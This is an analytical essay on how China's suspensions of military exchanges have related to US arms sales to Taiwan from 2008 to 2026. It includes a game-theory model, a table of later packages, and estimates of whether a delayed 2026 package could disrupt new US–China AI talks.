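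The next delay affected an upgrade that Taiwan had requested in November 2009 for the F-16A/B fighters it bought in 1992. In September 2010, the month Michael Schiffer went to Beijing to restart military talks, the State Department apparently stopped work on the price and availability data that Taiwan needed for its budget. Observers expected Congress to receive a notification early in 2011, probably after Hu Jintao's state visit, but Taiwan received the pricing data only in August 2011 and Congress received the notification on 21 September.

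The diplomatic calendar left few openings for a notification in 2011. Gates, General Chen Bingde and Admiral Mullen made their long-delayed visits between January and July, and Vice President Joe Biden went to China in August. Senior American officials were due in Beijing in October, and three international summits followed in November. The notification came between Biden's visit and the October meetings. It was also less than four months before Taiwan's presidential election, and one argument for the upgrade was that it would support political stability on the island.

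Even before the freezes, American officials scheduled dealings with Taiwan around Chinese visits. In September 2005, the Bush administration postponed confidential security talks with Taiwan by a couple of weeks because Hu was due in Washington. Even if China had never suspended a military exchange, a president would have had reason to avoid announcing an arms sale near a summit, because China could cancel the summit too. After the freezes, officials also had to schedule around visits by generals and defence secretaries, which may have delayed arms sales to Taiwan by several months in 2011.

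Delays cost Taiwan money even when a sale went through. According to Kan, splitting the Patriot order between 2008 and 2010 added about $2 billion to its cost. Taiwan's defence ministry also had to return some $1.7 billion from its 2007–2009 budgets because Washington had not approved the fighters, the submarine study or the Black Hawks in time. The ministry said that unspent money led to smaller budgets later. American delays thus contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, so that spending is not a fully independent explanation for the sales that did not happen.

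### The submarines

Bush offered Taiwan eight diesel-electric submarines in April 2001, and the programme was in trouble long before the freezes. Taiwan's politicians argued for years over the cost. Press reports in 2006 alleged that the US Navy was obstructing the sale, partly to protect its own nuclear-powered fleet from competition from cheaper boats. The two governments agreed to start with a $360 million design study, and in December 2007 Taiwan's legislature approved about a sixth of that money. The US Navy accepted Taiwan's request in January 2008 and sent a team to Taiwan in March to discuss the details.

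Bush left the submarine design study out of the October 2008 arms package. His administration had said it could accept payment in instalments, so Taiwan's partial funding of the study was not a formal obstacle. Ma's government had also been reviewing the submarine programme that year, though it decided to keep it. China had not yet imposed a freeze on the scale of the one that followed the package.

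Jeffrey Bader, then the senior official for East Asia on the National Security Council staff, described the January 2010 decision in his 2012 book, *Obama and China's Rise*. According to Kan's summary, the administration's senior officials decided not to go ahead with submarines because they did not consider them "defensive". The day after the notification, Bader met the Chinese ambassador and pointed out what the president had not approved. The ambassador replied that he had noticed and that it would soften China's reaction.

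Bader's account shows that officials expected the contents of a package to affect China's response and wanted credit for restraint. It is weaker evidence that they left the submarines out for that purpose. He spoke to the ambassador after the decision, when any diplomat would have stressed the omissions, and he attributed the decision to the nature of the weapon. That reason is open to doubt because the Taiwan Relations Act requires arms "of a defensive character", and Bush had approved submarines under the same law. The administration also said publicly that it had neither ruled the programme in nor ruled it out, so Taipei received a less clear answer than Beijing did.

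### Upgraded fighters instead of new ones

Taiwan tried to submit a request for 66 new F-16C/Ds in mid-2006, and again in February and June 2007. The Bush administration refused to accept it each time, but for changing reasons:

- **2006:** Taiwan had not yet funded the weapons that Bush had approved in 2001.
- **April 2007:** Washington objected to Taiwan's development of cruise missiles that could strike the mainland.
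- **June 2007:** Days after Taiwan's legislature voted money for the fighters, President Chen Shui-bian proposed a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name "Taiwan", which the United States opposed.
- **2008:** Ma had replaced Chen and the money was still available, but Bush did not want to act before the Beijing Olympics.

Taiwan removed most of these obstacles and still could not submit the request, which suggests that China's likely reaction mattered throughout, whatever the stated reason. But the refusals began more than two years before the first freeze, and American officials had worse things to fear from a fighter sale than cancelled visits. After President George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 F-16s in 1992, China left talks on arms control in the Middle East and transferred short-range missiles to Pakistan. Whether it did so in retaliation is disputed. *Chinese Reactions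 to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2012), by the US-Taiwan Business Council and the Project 2049 Institute, treats the sale as a pretext for what China would have done anyway, according to a summary by the political scientists Scott Kastner, William Reed and Ping-Kuei Chen.

In September 2011 Obama notified Congress of three programmes worth $5.9 billion. The largest, at $5.3 billion, would refit Taiwan's 145 older F-16A/Bs with modern radars and guided bombs. The others were $500 million for continued pilot training at a base in Arizona and $52 million for spare parts. Officials said the upgrade would give Taiwan "essentially the same quality" as new aircraft "at a far cheaper price", and would improve 145 fighters instead of adding 66 new ones.

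At the notified maximum, the upgrade cost roughly half as much per aircraft as buying new fighters, but more in total. It came to about $37 million per fighter, compared with about $71 million for each new one under Taiwan's 2009 estimate of $4.7 billion. Taiwan eventually signed for the upgrade at $3.7 billion, less than that estimate.

Kan also objects that Taiwan would gain no additional aircraft, although its older fighters of other types were wearing out. The upgrade work would not begin until 2017, and would then take about 24 fighters out of service at a time for five years. Taiwan's defence ministry expected the upgraded fighters to have 80 per cent of the F-16C/D's capabilities, with some features better than those of the US Air Force's own aircraft.

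Military judgement does not explain the choice very well either. Pentagon officials had been urging Taiwan since 2009 to stop trying to match China in numbers and to buy weapons that could survive a first attack. That is a reasonable argument against 66 new fighters, because Chinese missiles could destroy them on their runways, but it applies equally to spending $5.3 billion on old fighters that use the same runways.

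Taiwan's budget and politics explain more. The island might have struggled to pay for both programmes, and Ma's government did not always press for the new F-16C/Ds on military grounds. In May 2011 Ma presented them mainly as a source of strength in negotiations with Beijing, and his campaign manager called American arms "bargaining chips". By 2012 Ma was no longer emphasising the aircraft to visiting members of Congress. Congress did not require the sale either, and in December 2014 its armed services committees dropped a House provision that would have done so.

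The upgrade was still a substantial sale, and it included kits for turning ordinary bombs into guided ones. The United States had refused to sell Taiwan these kits in 2001 and 2006, according to press reports that Kan cites. Washington was therefore willing to sell Taiwan better weapons after two freezes than it had been before them. But new fighters would have been much more visible than the upgrade, and Beijing had singled them out for years. Concern about China probably helped prevent their sale, as it had under Bush. The freezes at most reinforced a policy that was already five years old.

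The similar size of the three packages might also reflect Chinese pressure. They were worth $6.5 billion, $6.4 billion and $5.9 billion, although their contents had little in common. US officials might have trimmed each package because they believed China would tolerate about $6 billion at a time, which would explain why they divided the Patriot order in 2008. The US-Taiwan Business Council suspected Bush of doing this. But Taiwan's ability to pay could have set a similar limit, and three packages are too few to show which explanation is right.

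### The gap from 2011 to 2015

After September 2011, Congress received no notification of a major sale to Taiwan for more than four years. The next package, in December 2015, was worth $1.83 billion and included two second-hand Perry-class frigates. The Diplomat's *On Taiwan Arms Sales, China's Bark May Be Worse Than Its Bite* (2015) reported that observers had expected the package for months and were not surprised by its contents. The administration does not seem to have publicly explained the gap.

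Taiwan already had a lot to pay for. The packages of 2008, 2010 and 2011 had a combined maximum price of $18.7 billion. Taiwan's defence budget for 2012 was $10.6 billion, of which 27 per cent, or about $2.9 billion, went to new equipment. At that rate, the three packages would have taken more than six years of equipment spending. Ma's government then cut the defence budget in 2013 and 2014, to about 2 per cent of economic output, although both main parties had endorsed a goal of 3 per cent. Taiwan was also trying to replace conscripts with volunteers, who cost more.

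The frigates had a separate legal timetable. Taiwan's 2014 budget included $175 million for two of them, but Congress did not authorise the transfer until December 2014, and notification took another year. There is therefore little sign of a backlog like the one in 2008, when Taiwan had money ready for a list of approved weapons.

The absence of a backlog does not show whether the freezes affected US decisions, because the United States can prevent a backlog by refusing to accept requests. Taiwan still budgeted for F-16C/Ds and a submarine design in 2012 and 2013. In June 2013 a Pentagon official told a congressman that the department had reviewed the 2008 submarine request and made no decision. During the same years the administration was expanding its contacts with the PLA, whose navy first joined RIMPAC, a large US-led exercise near Hawaii, in the summer of 2014. Having more contacts to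 lose than in 2008 might have made Washington more reluctant to approve a controversial sale, but no document or memoir yet connects the two. Taiwan's budget is the better-supported explanation for most of the gap.

### A model of sales and sanctions

In *Mostly Bark, Little Bite*, Kastner, Reed and Chen (2013) used game theory to examine why China retaliates so mildly over US arms sales when it has punished other governments more severely. China imposed sanctions on the Netherlands and France for selling weapons to Taiwan, and both countries stopped selling them. The article contains a formal model and historical examples, but no dataset of sales and responses.

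In the model, the United States announces a sale of size *x*. China can accept it or threaten low, medium or high sanctions. The United States then proceeds or withdraws, and if it proceeds, China decides whether to carry out the threat. China does not know whether the United States is strongly committed to Taiwan, and assigns probability *α* to the possibility that it is not.

An uncommitted United States gains *x* from selling, loses *s* if China imposes sanctions, and loses *a* in reputation if it withdraws an announced sale. It therefore proceeds whenever *s* is smaller than *x + a*. A committed United States gains more from the same sale and so will tolerate heavier sanctions. Kastner and colleagues then assume the following:

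- Low sanctions stop neither type of United States.
- Medium sanctions stop only the uncommitted type.
- High sanctions would stop both, but they would cost China so much that it would never carry them out.

China may still use low sanctions because silence is humiliating at home. If silence costs *w* for each unit of arms, low sanctions are worthwhile when *wx* exceeds their cost. Medium sanctions offer a chance of stopping the sale but carry an additional risk. If the United States proceeds despite them, everyone learns that it is committed, and Taiwan can take a bolder position. With *q* as the cost to China of facing each type, China prefers medium to low sanctions when

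*αx* > (1 − *α*)*s*(medium) − *s*(low) + *α*(1 − *α*)(*q*(committed) − *q*(uncommitted))²

The left side is the expected gain from stopping the sale. The right side combines the difference in expected sanction costs with the cost of learning whether Washington is committed. China should therefore respond more strongly to larger sales, and less strongly when it already believes that Washington is committed or when proof of that commitment would embolden Taiwan. Kastner and colleagues conclude from the last point that, counterintuitively, China should be more willing to punish the United States when the Kuomintang, Ma's party, governs Taiwan, because that party is less likely to use American support to move towards independence.

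The two freezes fit this prediction, since both came under Ma and followed large sales. A suspension of military exchanges corresponds most closely to a low sanction, which satisfies domestic opinion in China without changing US decisions. But the model is not evidence that the freezes had no effect, because Kastner and colleagues assume that low sanctions never stop a sale. They also take the size of the sale as given, whereas a US president can choose it with China's response in mind. If the United States kept sales below the size at which China would impose medium sanctions, it would never withdraw an announced sale, and China would respond only mildly. The record would then look the same as it does now, even though Chinese pressure had made every sale smaller.

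### Fear of the next freeze

A freeze has much more influence before Congress is notified of a sale than after. Beforehand, a president can avoid the freeze entirely by waiting, or by removing the weapon most likely to provoke Beijing, and the public may never find out. After notification, withdrawing the sale would restore only some meetings, and it would anger Congress, alarm Taiwan and show China that freezes work. The same president might therefore delay a sale to avoid a freeze but refuse to cancel it once a freeze has begun.

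Some Chinese officers wanted the freezes to influence later US decisions. According to Romberg, Rear Admiral Yang Yi wanted penalties that would "mold" American policy options, and other commentators in early 2010 spoke of changing the rules to limit Washington's choices. For them, a freeze that failed to reverse the current arms package could still succeed if US officials remembered it when considering the next one.

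After 2008, American officials knew that a large arms package would probably lead China to suspend military exchanges, but that the suspension would be partial and would end without American concessions. The prospect of a suspension made a sale look riskier, although the limited damage made that risk easier to accept. A suspension mainly affects the Pentagon, which is only one of the agencies that approve a sale. The White House and the State Department are more likely to worry about summits, trade and nuclear diplomacy. It is therefore doubtful that fear of losing military contacts alone ever kept a weapon from Taiwan. That fear could more easily have affected the timing of a sale.

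### The argument over leverage

Critics of the Pentagon's policy argued that American officials had given the PLA leverage by showing how much they valued the contacts. China, they said, could suspend the contacts with little harm to itself and make Washington ask to resume them. Supporters replied that the talks served American interests however Beijing used them. In her study of military contacts, Kan lists the benefits they had in mind, including a lower risk of conflict, more knowledge of the PLA, less tension over Taiwan and the search for missing servicemen.

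Both arguments can be right, because contacts give China leverage only if they are valuable to the United States. The two sides disagree about whether Washington would make concessions on Taiwan to keep the contacts. Critics can cite the delays of 2008 and 2010 and Bader's conversation with the ambassador. Supporters can cite Gates, who wanted military contacts more than almost anyone in the government but defended the arms sales in public when the PLA refused to receive him in June 2010.

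The side more eager for military contacts also changed over time. After the aircraft collision of 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted contacts, and the PLA long sought a visit from him as proof that relations had fully recovered. He went to China in October 2005. Three years later, the Pentagon was asking for contacts. The critics wanted it to return to something like Rumsfeld's position and show less eagerness, but American officers would then have had fewer chances to raise the dangers at sea.

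Others drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to end the sales. *A Farewell to Arms*, by Chen, Kastner and Reed, describes scholars and former officials who believed that a smaller commitment to Taiwan would improve relations with China. In their 2013 article, the three doubted this because China's mild retaliation suggested that the sales did not greatly restrict cooperation. The article quotes a similar conclusion by the US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute that China was "unlikely to challenge any fundamental U.S. interests" over future sales. Both organisations favoured the sales, but the outcome of the two freezes supports their conclusion.

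A more practical proposal was to limit the president's freedom to choose when sales go forward. Kan gives Congress two options, which are to return to Bush's 2001 policy of considering requests as they arrive or to the old yearly arms talks. If each sale went forward when it was ready, Beijing would have less reason to hope that pressure could delay it. China might still cancel exchanges, as it did after the separate notifications of 2007, but US officials would no longer hold a backlog of finished cases until a convenient time.

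## How China answered later arms sales

Between February 2010 and mid-November 2026, American presidents notified Congress of nine more arms packages for Taiwan worth over $1 billion each. China is not known to have answered any of them with a suspension as broad as those of 2008 and 2010. These later sales are a fairer test of how often an arms sale leads to a freeze, because looking only at the 2008 and 2010 freezes leaves out sales that did not lead to one.

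The table lists the nine packages, counting notifications a few days apart as one. It also includes the smaller sales of June 2024, because China cited arms sales when it broke off nuclear talks the next month. "None known" means neither government is known to have announced a suspension over that sale.

| Notified | Value | Chinese response beyond protests | Talks affected | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
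| September 2011 | $5.9 billion | None known | Some military exchanges postponed | Unclear; senior talks met after 11 weeks |
| December 2015 | $1.83 billion | Threat of sanctions on firms | None known | – |
| June 2017 | $1.4 billion | None known | None known | – |
| July 2019 | $2.2 billion | Threat of sanctions on firms | None known | – |
| August 2019 | $8 billion | Threat of sanctions on firms | None known | – |
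| October 2020 | $4.2 billion | Sanctions on three firms | None known | – |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion | Sanctions on two executives | Already suspended for another reason | – |
| June 2024 | $660 million | Sanctions on Lockheed Martin subsidiaries | Arms control and non-proliferation consultations | No further round before Biden left office |
| October 2024 | $2 billion | Promise of countermeasures | One meeting of defence ministers refused | Ministers next met about 11 months later |
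| December 2025 | $11.1 billion | Sanctions on 20 firms and 10 executives; large exercises | Planning for a Pentagon official's visit broken off | Under discussion again by May 2026 |

The September 2022 package is not a useful test of whether China suspends military talks over arms sales, because China had already cut off most of them the month before, when House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. That suspension, the longest of the period, was unrelated to an arms sale and ended only after a summit in November 2023.

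Of the other eight packages, three led China to cut some contact with the Pentagon. The number may be higher, since a quiet postponement can go unnoticed. For example, the planning that China broke off after December 2025 became public only in May 2026, through unnamed sources.

### From 2011 to 2020

The F-16 upgrade package of September 2011 is the best comparison with the two freezes. It was almost as large as the earlier packages, Obama was still president, and Ma Ying-jeou still governed Taiwan. China postponed some exchanges, but Michèle Flournoy and General Ma Xiaotian held the Defense Consultative Talks in Beijing on 7 December, 77 days after the notification and almost exactly a year after the previous round. During the two freezes, the same talks were held nearly nine months and just over ten months after the notifications.

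China had some reason to respond more mildly in 2011. The arms package left out the new fighters that Beijing had warned about for years. Xi Jinping, then vice president and Hu Jintao's expected successor, was also due to visit Washington in February 2012. A long freeze would have disrupted that trip, much as one would have disrupted Hu's a year earlier.

In August 2019 Donald Trump's administration notified Congress of a sale Beijing had been trying to prevent, of 66 new F-16s to Taiwan. Taiwan had first tried to order that number in 2006. The sale was worth $8 billion, more than the entire package of either 2008 or 2010. China threatened sanctions on the companies involved, but the Chinese and US defence ministers still met in Bangkok three months later. China and the United States were already in a trade war, and Beijing may have seen little point in starting another dispute.

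On 26 October 2020, China announced sanctions on Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing's defence business over that month's US arms sales to Taiwan. But two days later, American and Chinese officers met by video for the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communications.

In September 2018 China recalled its naval commander from a visit to the United States and postponed talks between the two joint staffs, in protest at American sanctions on the PLA's procurement department for buying Russian weapons. Two days later, Congress received notice of $330 million in spare parts for Taiwan's aircraft. Matching arms sales to cancelled meetings by date alone would therefore misclassify this as a freeze over Taiwan.

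The model by Kastner, Reed and Chen offers one explanation for the quiet years. It predicts that China will punish Washington more readily when the Kuomintang governs Taiwan. This fits the sales of 2017 to 2020, which came after the rival Democratic Progressive Party took office in May 2016. It fits the December 2015 sale less well, because the Kuomintang was still in power and China only threatened companies, though that package was also much smaller.

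### Sanctions and exercises

China now usually responds to arms sales by sanctioning companies, a step it threatened in 2010 but apparently never took. It passed a dedicated sanctions law in June 2021, and since then it has often sanctioned firms or their executives after a sale.

Sanctions are a convenient substitute for suspending military exchanges, because they let China show anger within days and still hold the meetings it wants. On 7 January 2024, for example, China announced sanctions on five American defence companies over arms sales to Taiwan. The next day, a PLA delegation began two days of Defense Policy Coordination Talks at the Pentagon, the first since Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

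Large exercises around Taiwan are harder to connect with arms sales. The PLA held them after Pelosi's visit in August 2022, President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024 and his National Day speech that October, all of which were political events. The exercises of late December 2025 came within two weeks of a record arms package, but they had more than one cause. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine that favours military restraint, noted that China was also angry with Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, over statements about Taiwan that November.

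### The two refusals of 2024

On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held their first such talks in several years in November 2023 and did not hold another round before Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

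China had also postponed non-proliferation or arms control talks in both earlier freezes. In 2024 it kept the military channels open, and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks went ahead in Beijing that September. The size of the sales does not explain why China suspended the arms control talks. The June 2024 sales, of small attack drones and aircraft parts, were worth about a twelfth as much as the F-16 sale, which had not led China to suspend any talks.

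Arms sales may not have been the main reason China left the talks. China was enlarging its nuclear arsenal and had shown little interest in limiting it. The State Department complained that Beijing was copying Russia, which had refused to discuss arms control while it was at odds with the United States over other matters. On that view, China wanted to leave the talks anyway and used Taiwan as an explanation that the Chinese public would accept.

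The next case came in November 2024, when China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, declined to meet Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at a gathering of Asian defence ministers in Laos. A senior American defence official told reporters that China had cited arms sales to Taiwan (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Defense News). Congress had received notice of $2 billion in radars and air-defence systems less than four weeks earlier. But the official doubted that arms sales were the real reason, and pointed out that China had given several others for refusing talks in recent years, including sanctions and the American downing of a Chinese balloon.

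Whatever the reason, the refusal was narrow. PLA officers had hosted an American delegation for maritime safety talks at Qingdao on 6–8 November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024), between the sale and the refusal. Biden and Xi met in Peru days before the gathering in Laos. There was also little to gain from seeing Austin, who had just two months left in office, as Bush's officials had when the PLA turned down David Sedney in December 2008.

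The two countries' defence chiefs next met in Malaysia in October 2025. Arms sales do not explain the whole gap, because the United States had a new administration by then and the two governments had spent much of 2025 fighting over tariffs.

### The record package of December 2025

On 13 November 2025, Trump's second administration notified Congress of its first arms sale to Taiwan, a small one of $330 million in aircraft parts. Five days later, American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii for maritime safety talks. The Chinese navy called the talks "frank and constructive", according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain, a shipping news site.

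The package of 17 December, at $11.1 billion, was the largest ever notified for Taiwan in one day. The Taiwan Security Monitor counts eight sales in it and classes five of them, worth about $6.9 billion, as "asymmetric", meant to inflict heavy losses on an invader without matching China's forces ship for ship. They included rocket launchers with missiles that can reach the Chinese coast. According to Responsible Statecraft, the sale surprised Chinese officials because Trump and Xi had met on good terms in South Korea less than two months earlier.

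China announced its sanctions on 26 December and began its exercises three days later. It is less clear whether it also cut any talks, partly because there were few left to cut. The maritime talks had been held in November. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks had taken place on 15–16 December, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon), ending the day before the notification. Neither meeting was due again for months. The absence of reported cancellations that winter is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than it seems.

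Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy (Flournoy's post in 2009–11), had been negotiating a visit to Beijing. China did cancel a round of those negotiations after the December package, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package* (May 2026). By May the two sides were discussing a summer visit, but China had signalled that it could not approve one until Trump decided about the next package. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, according to The Standard's *Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package*.

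Politico gave a similar account in August, reporting that Colby had still not been invited. It quoted Randy Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought the $11 billion sale had made Beijing less receptive to Colby. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin summarised the story and doubted it (胡 (2026), in *中国拒绝美鹰派副防长访华？*). Politico also raised two possible explanations unrelated to the sale, that under secretaries for policy had not travelled to Beijing on their own in recent years and that no Chinese official holds an equivalent post. Flournoy had made the trip earlier, in 2009 and 2011.

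Senior contact nevertheless continued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in mid-May 2026, about five months after the notification. It was the first visit by an American defence secretary since 2018. After the much smaller packages of 2008 and 2010, top-level visits had taken more than eleven months to resume. Lower-level officials held the maritime safety talks in Honolulu on 28–29 May (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026), a week after the Financial Times reported that China was holding up Colby's trip.

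### The package held back in 2026

China held up Colby's visit over a sale that Trump had not yet approved, which put pressure on him while he could still delay the sale quietly. In 2008 and 2010, China froze military exchanges only after the US government had notified Congress of the sales.

The sale was worth about $14 billion and included Patriot interceptors and NASAMS, a ground-based air-defence system. Congress cleared it informally in January 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk. The Financial Times reported that the administration had planned to send the formal notification in February but put it off after Beijing complained.

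After meeting Xi in May, Trump said he was holding the sale "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip". He also said he had discussed arms sales with Xi "in great detail", which Glaser and Munk consider at odds with the spirit of the Six Assurances.

China then made a larger threat, telling Washington in September that it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved any new arms sale beforehand, according to several sources cited in *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026), a Kyodo News report published by The Straits Times. Kyodo thought Trump badly wanted a diplomatic success before the November congressional elections. The visit went ahead on 24 September with the package still unannounced, and the two presidents reached agreements on AI and military crisis communications.

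Several people had expected the sale to go ahead sooner. In early August, Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, said that Trump would soon send it to Congress and that relations with Beijing would not affect it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). But two days after the summit, analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) predicted another delay because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more before the end of the year.

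The second prediction was more accurate. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) recorded no new notifications for Taiwan in October. On 16 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), still described the package as stalled. Eleven months had passed since the last notification, about as long as the gap of 2007–08.

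### What held it back

The administration attributes its pause of the sale to the war with Iran. In May the acting secretary of the Navy told a congressional hearing that the pause was meant to keep enough munitions for US forces, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo*. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence specialist in Taiwan, told the Associated Press that delays in American arms sales were not a political issue, because manufacturers could not build so many missiles in a short time.

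Shortages explain late deliveries better than they explain a late notification. Notifying Congress of a sale does not reduce American stocks, and delivery can be many years away. Taiwan received the first two of the F-16s notified in August 2019 only in October 2026. The dates also fit this explanation poorly, because the notification was due in February and the war began only at the end of that month. Low stocks may well have given officials another reason to wait from March onwards, especially for Patriots, but they probably did not cause the first postponement.

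Concern for the meetings with Xi fits the sequence of events better, and the evidence for it is unusually direct. Trump himself described the sale as a bargaining chip, whereas in 2008 outsiders had to infer a political motive from officials' contradictory statements. The evidence is still incomplete, because Trump never said what he wanted in return and may have been presenting an ordinary delay as a strategy.

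Analysts disagreed about how much China hoped to gain. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, told the Financial Times that Beijing knew Trump would not end arms sales and only wanted to spare Xi the embarrassment of an announcement before his visit to Washington. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute suspected a larger aim, and expected China to use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get the package delayed, divided or downgraded.

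If Wilder was right, China had what it wanted by the end of September. But the package was still on hold in mid-November, when Trump was due to see Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Beijing may have been asking for more than Wilder thought, or Trump may have chosen to extend the delay because each new meeting gave him another reason to wait.

Military contacts probably mattered much less than the summits. Hegseth had already been to Beijing, so the Pentagon had high-level contact, and a visit by Colby mattered little compared with $14 billion of weapons. China seems to have thought so too. When it wanted to be sure of stopping an announcement in September, it threatened the presidents' meeting.

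The two militaries kept talking during the autumn. Their crisis communications group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November, which China's defence ministry confirmed on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). When a reporter asked about rumours that Hegseth and the head of Indo-Pacific Command would soon visit China, the ministry's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied them, but said that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military". The two sides then held maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

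All of these meetings took place while Trump was holding the sale back, so they don't show whether China would continue them after Congress was notified. Glaser and Munk expect China's reaction to grow harsher the longer the hold lasts. They want the administration to begin with a small group of weapons and send the rest soon afterwards. But unless the remaining sales followed quickly, dividing the package would give Beijing part of what Cooper thinks it wants.

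## What the pattern predicts for US–China AI channels

If Trump sends the delayed $14 billion arms package to Congress, it will be the first large sale to Taiwan since he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI. China could respond by suspending those talks, as it suspended military contacts in 2008 and 2010. The risk depends on how often China suspends contacts and on whether it treats AI talks more like military exchanges or trade negotiations.

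### The channels in early December 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had described the aim as a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side at the first official AI talks with China under Trump, in September.

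Those talks took place shortly before the September summit, as part of the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials run the consultations. The White House's 2025 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* names Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's representative, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American representatives. The same three prepared for the summit in a video call in July 2026, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

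After the summit, the White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed them in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, but they differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. China wrote that the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", and the White House wrote "by" November.

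The incident channel is much less developed than the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent focused on the channel in the talks before the summit, but neither government seems to have said which agency will operate it. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in November that the two countries were still setting it up.

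The military memorandum is a separate project. After its eight numbered points, the Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The same sentence commits them to continuing the search for missing American servicemen, which China did not suspend during either freeze. The Pentagon's policy office and the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation led the crisis communications meeting of 2–3 November (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Two weeks later the Russian magazine Profil (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the memorandum. Negotiators hoped to finish it before the presidents met in Shenzhen, but neither side is known to have announced a signing there.

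It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That was an understanding between the presidents, not a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next session as set for that month. Neither government is known to have announced that it was held.

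### How likely is a freeze?

Suppose an analyst knows only the 2008 and 2010 packages, both of which led to freezes, and begins by treating every freeze rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After *f* freezes in *n* sales, the estimated rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *f* + 1 and *n* − *f* + 1, and its mean is

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

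With two freezes in two sales, the mean estimate of the freeze rate is 3/4, or 75 per cent. The probability that the true rate lies below some value *p* is *p*³, so the 5th percentile is the cube root of 0.05, about 37 per cent. On these figures a freeze looks likely, and even a cautious estimate of the chance is above one in three.

The calculation is correct, but the sample is useless for this purpose. The formula is valid only if the analyst chose the sales without regard to what followed them, but these two are well known because China froze contacts afterwards. Anyone who picks two coin tosses because they came up heads will also get an estimate of 75 per cent, however the coin is weighted.

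Including later sales gives a better estimate. Between October 2008 and December 2025, presidents notified Congress of eleven arms packages worth over $1 billion each. The table excludes the September 2022 package because China had already suspended most military talks by then. It applies the same formula to the other ten packages and to some smaller groups of them. A "broad" freeze is on the scale of 2008 or 2010, while "any" includes even a single refused meeting. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

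| Packages counted | Type of freeze | Result | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2010 only | Broad | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37–98% |
| All ten over $1 billion | Broad | 2 of 10 | 25% | 8–47% |
| The five over $5 billion | Broad | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15–73% |
| The seven under Xi Jinping | Broad | 0 of 7 | 11% | 1–31% |
| All ten over $1 billion | Any | 5 of 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
| The five over $5 billion | Any | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42–94% |

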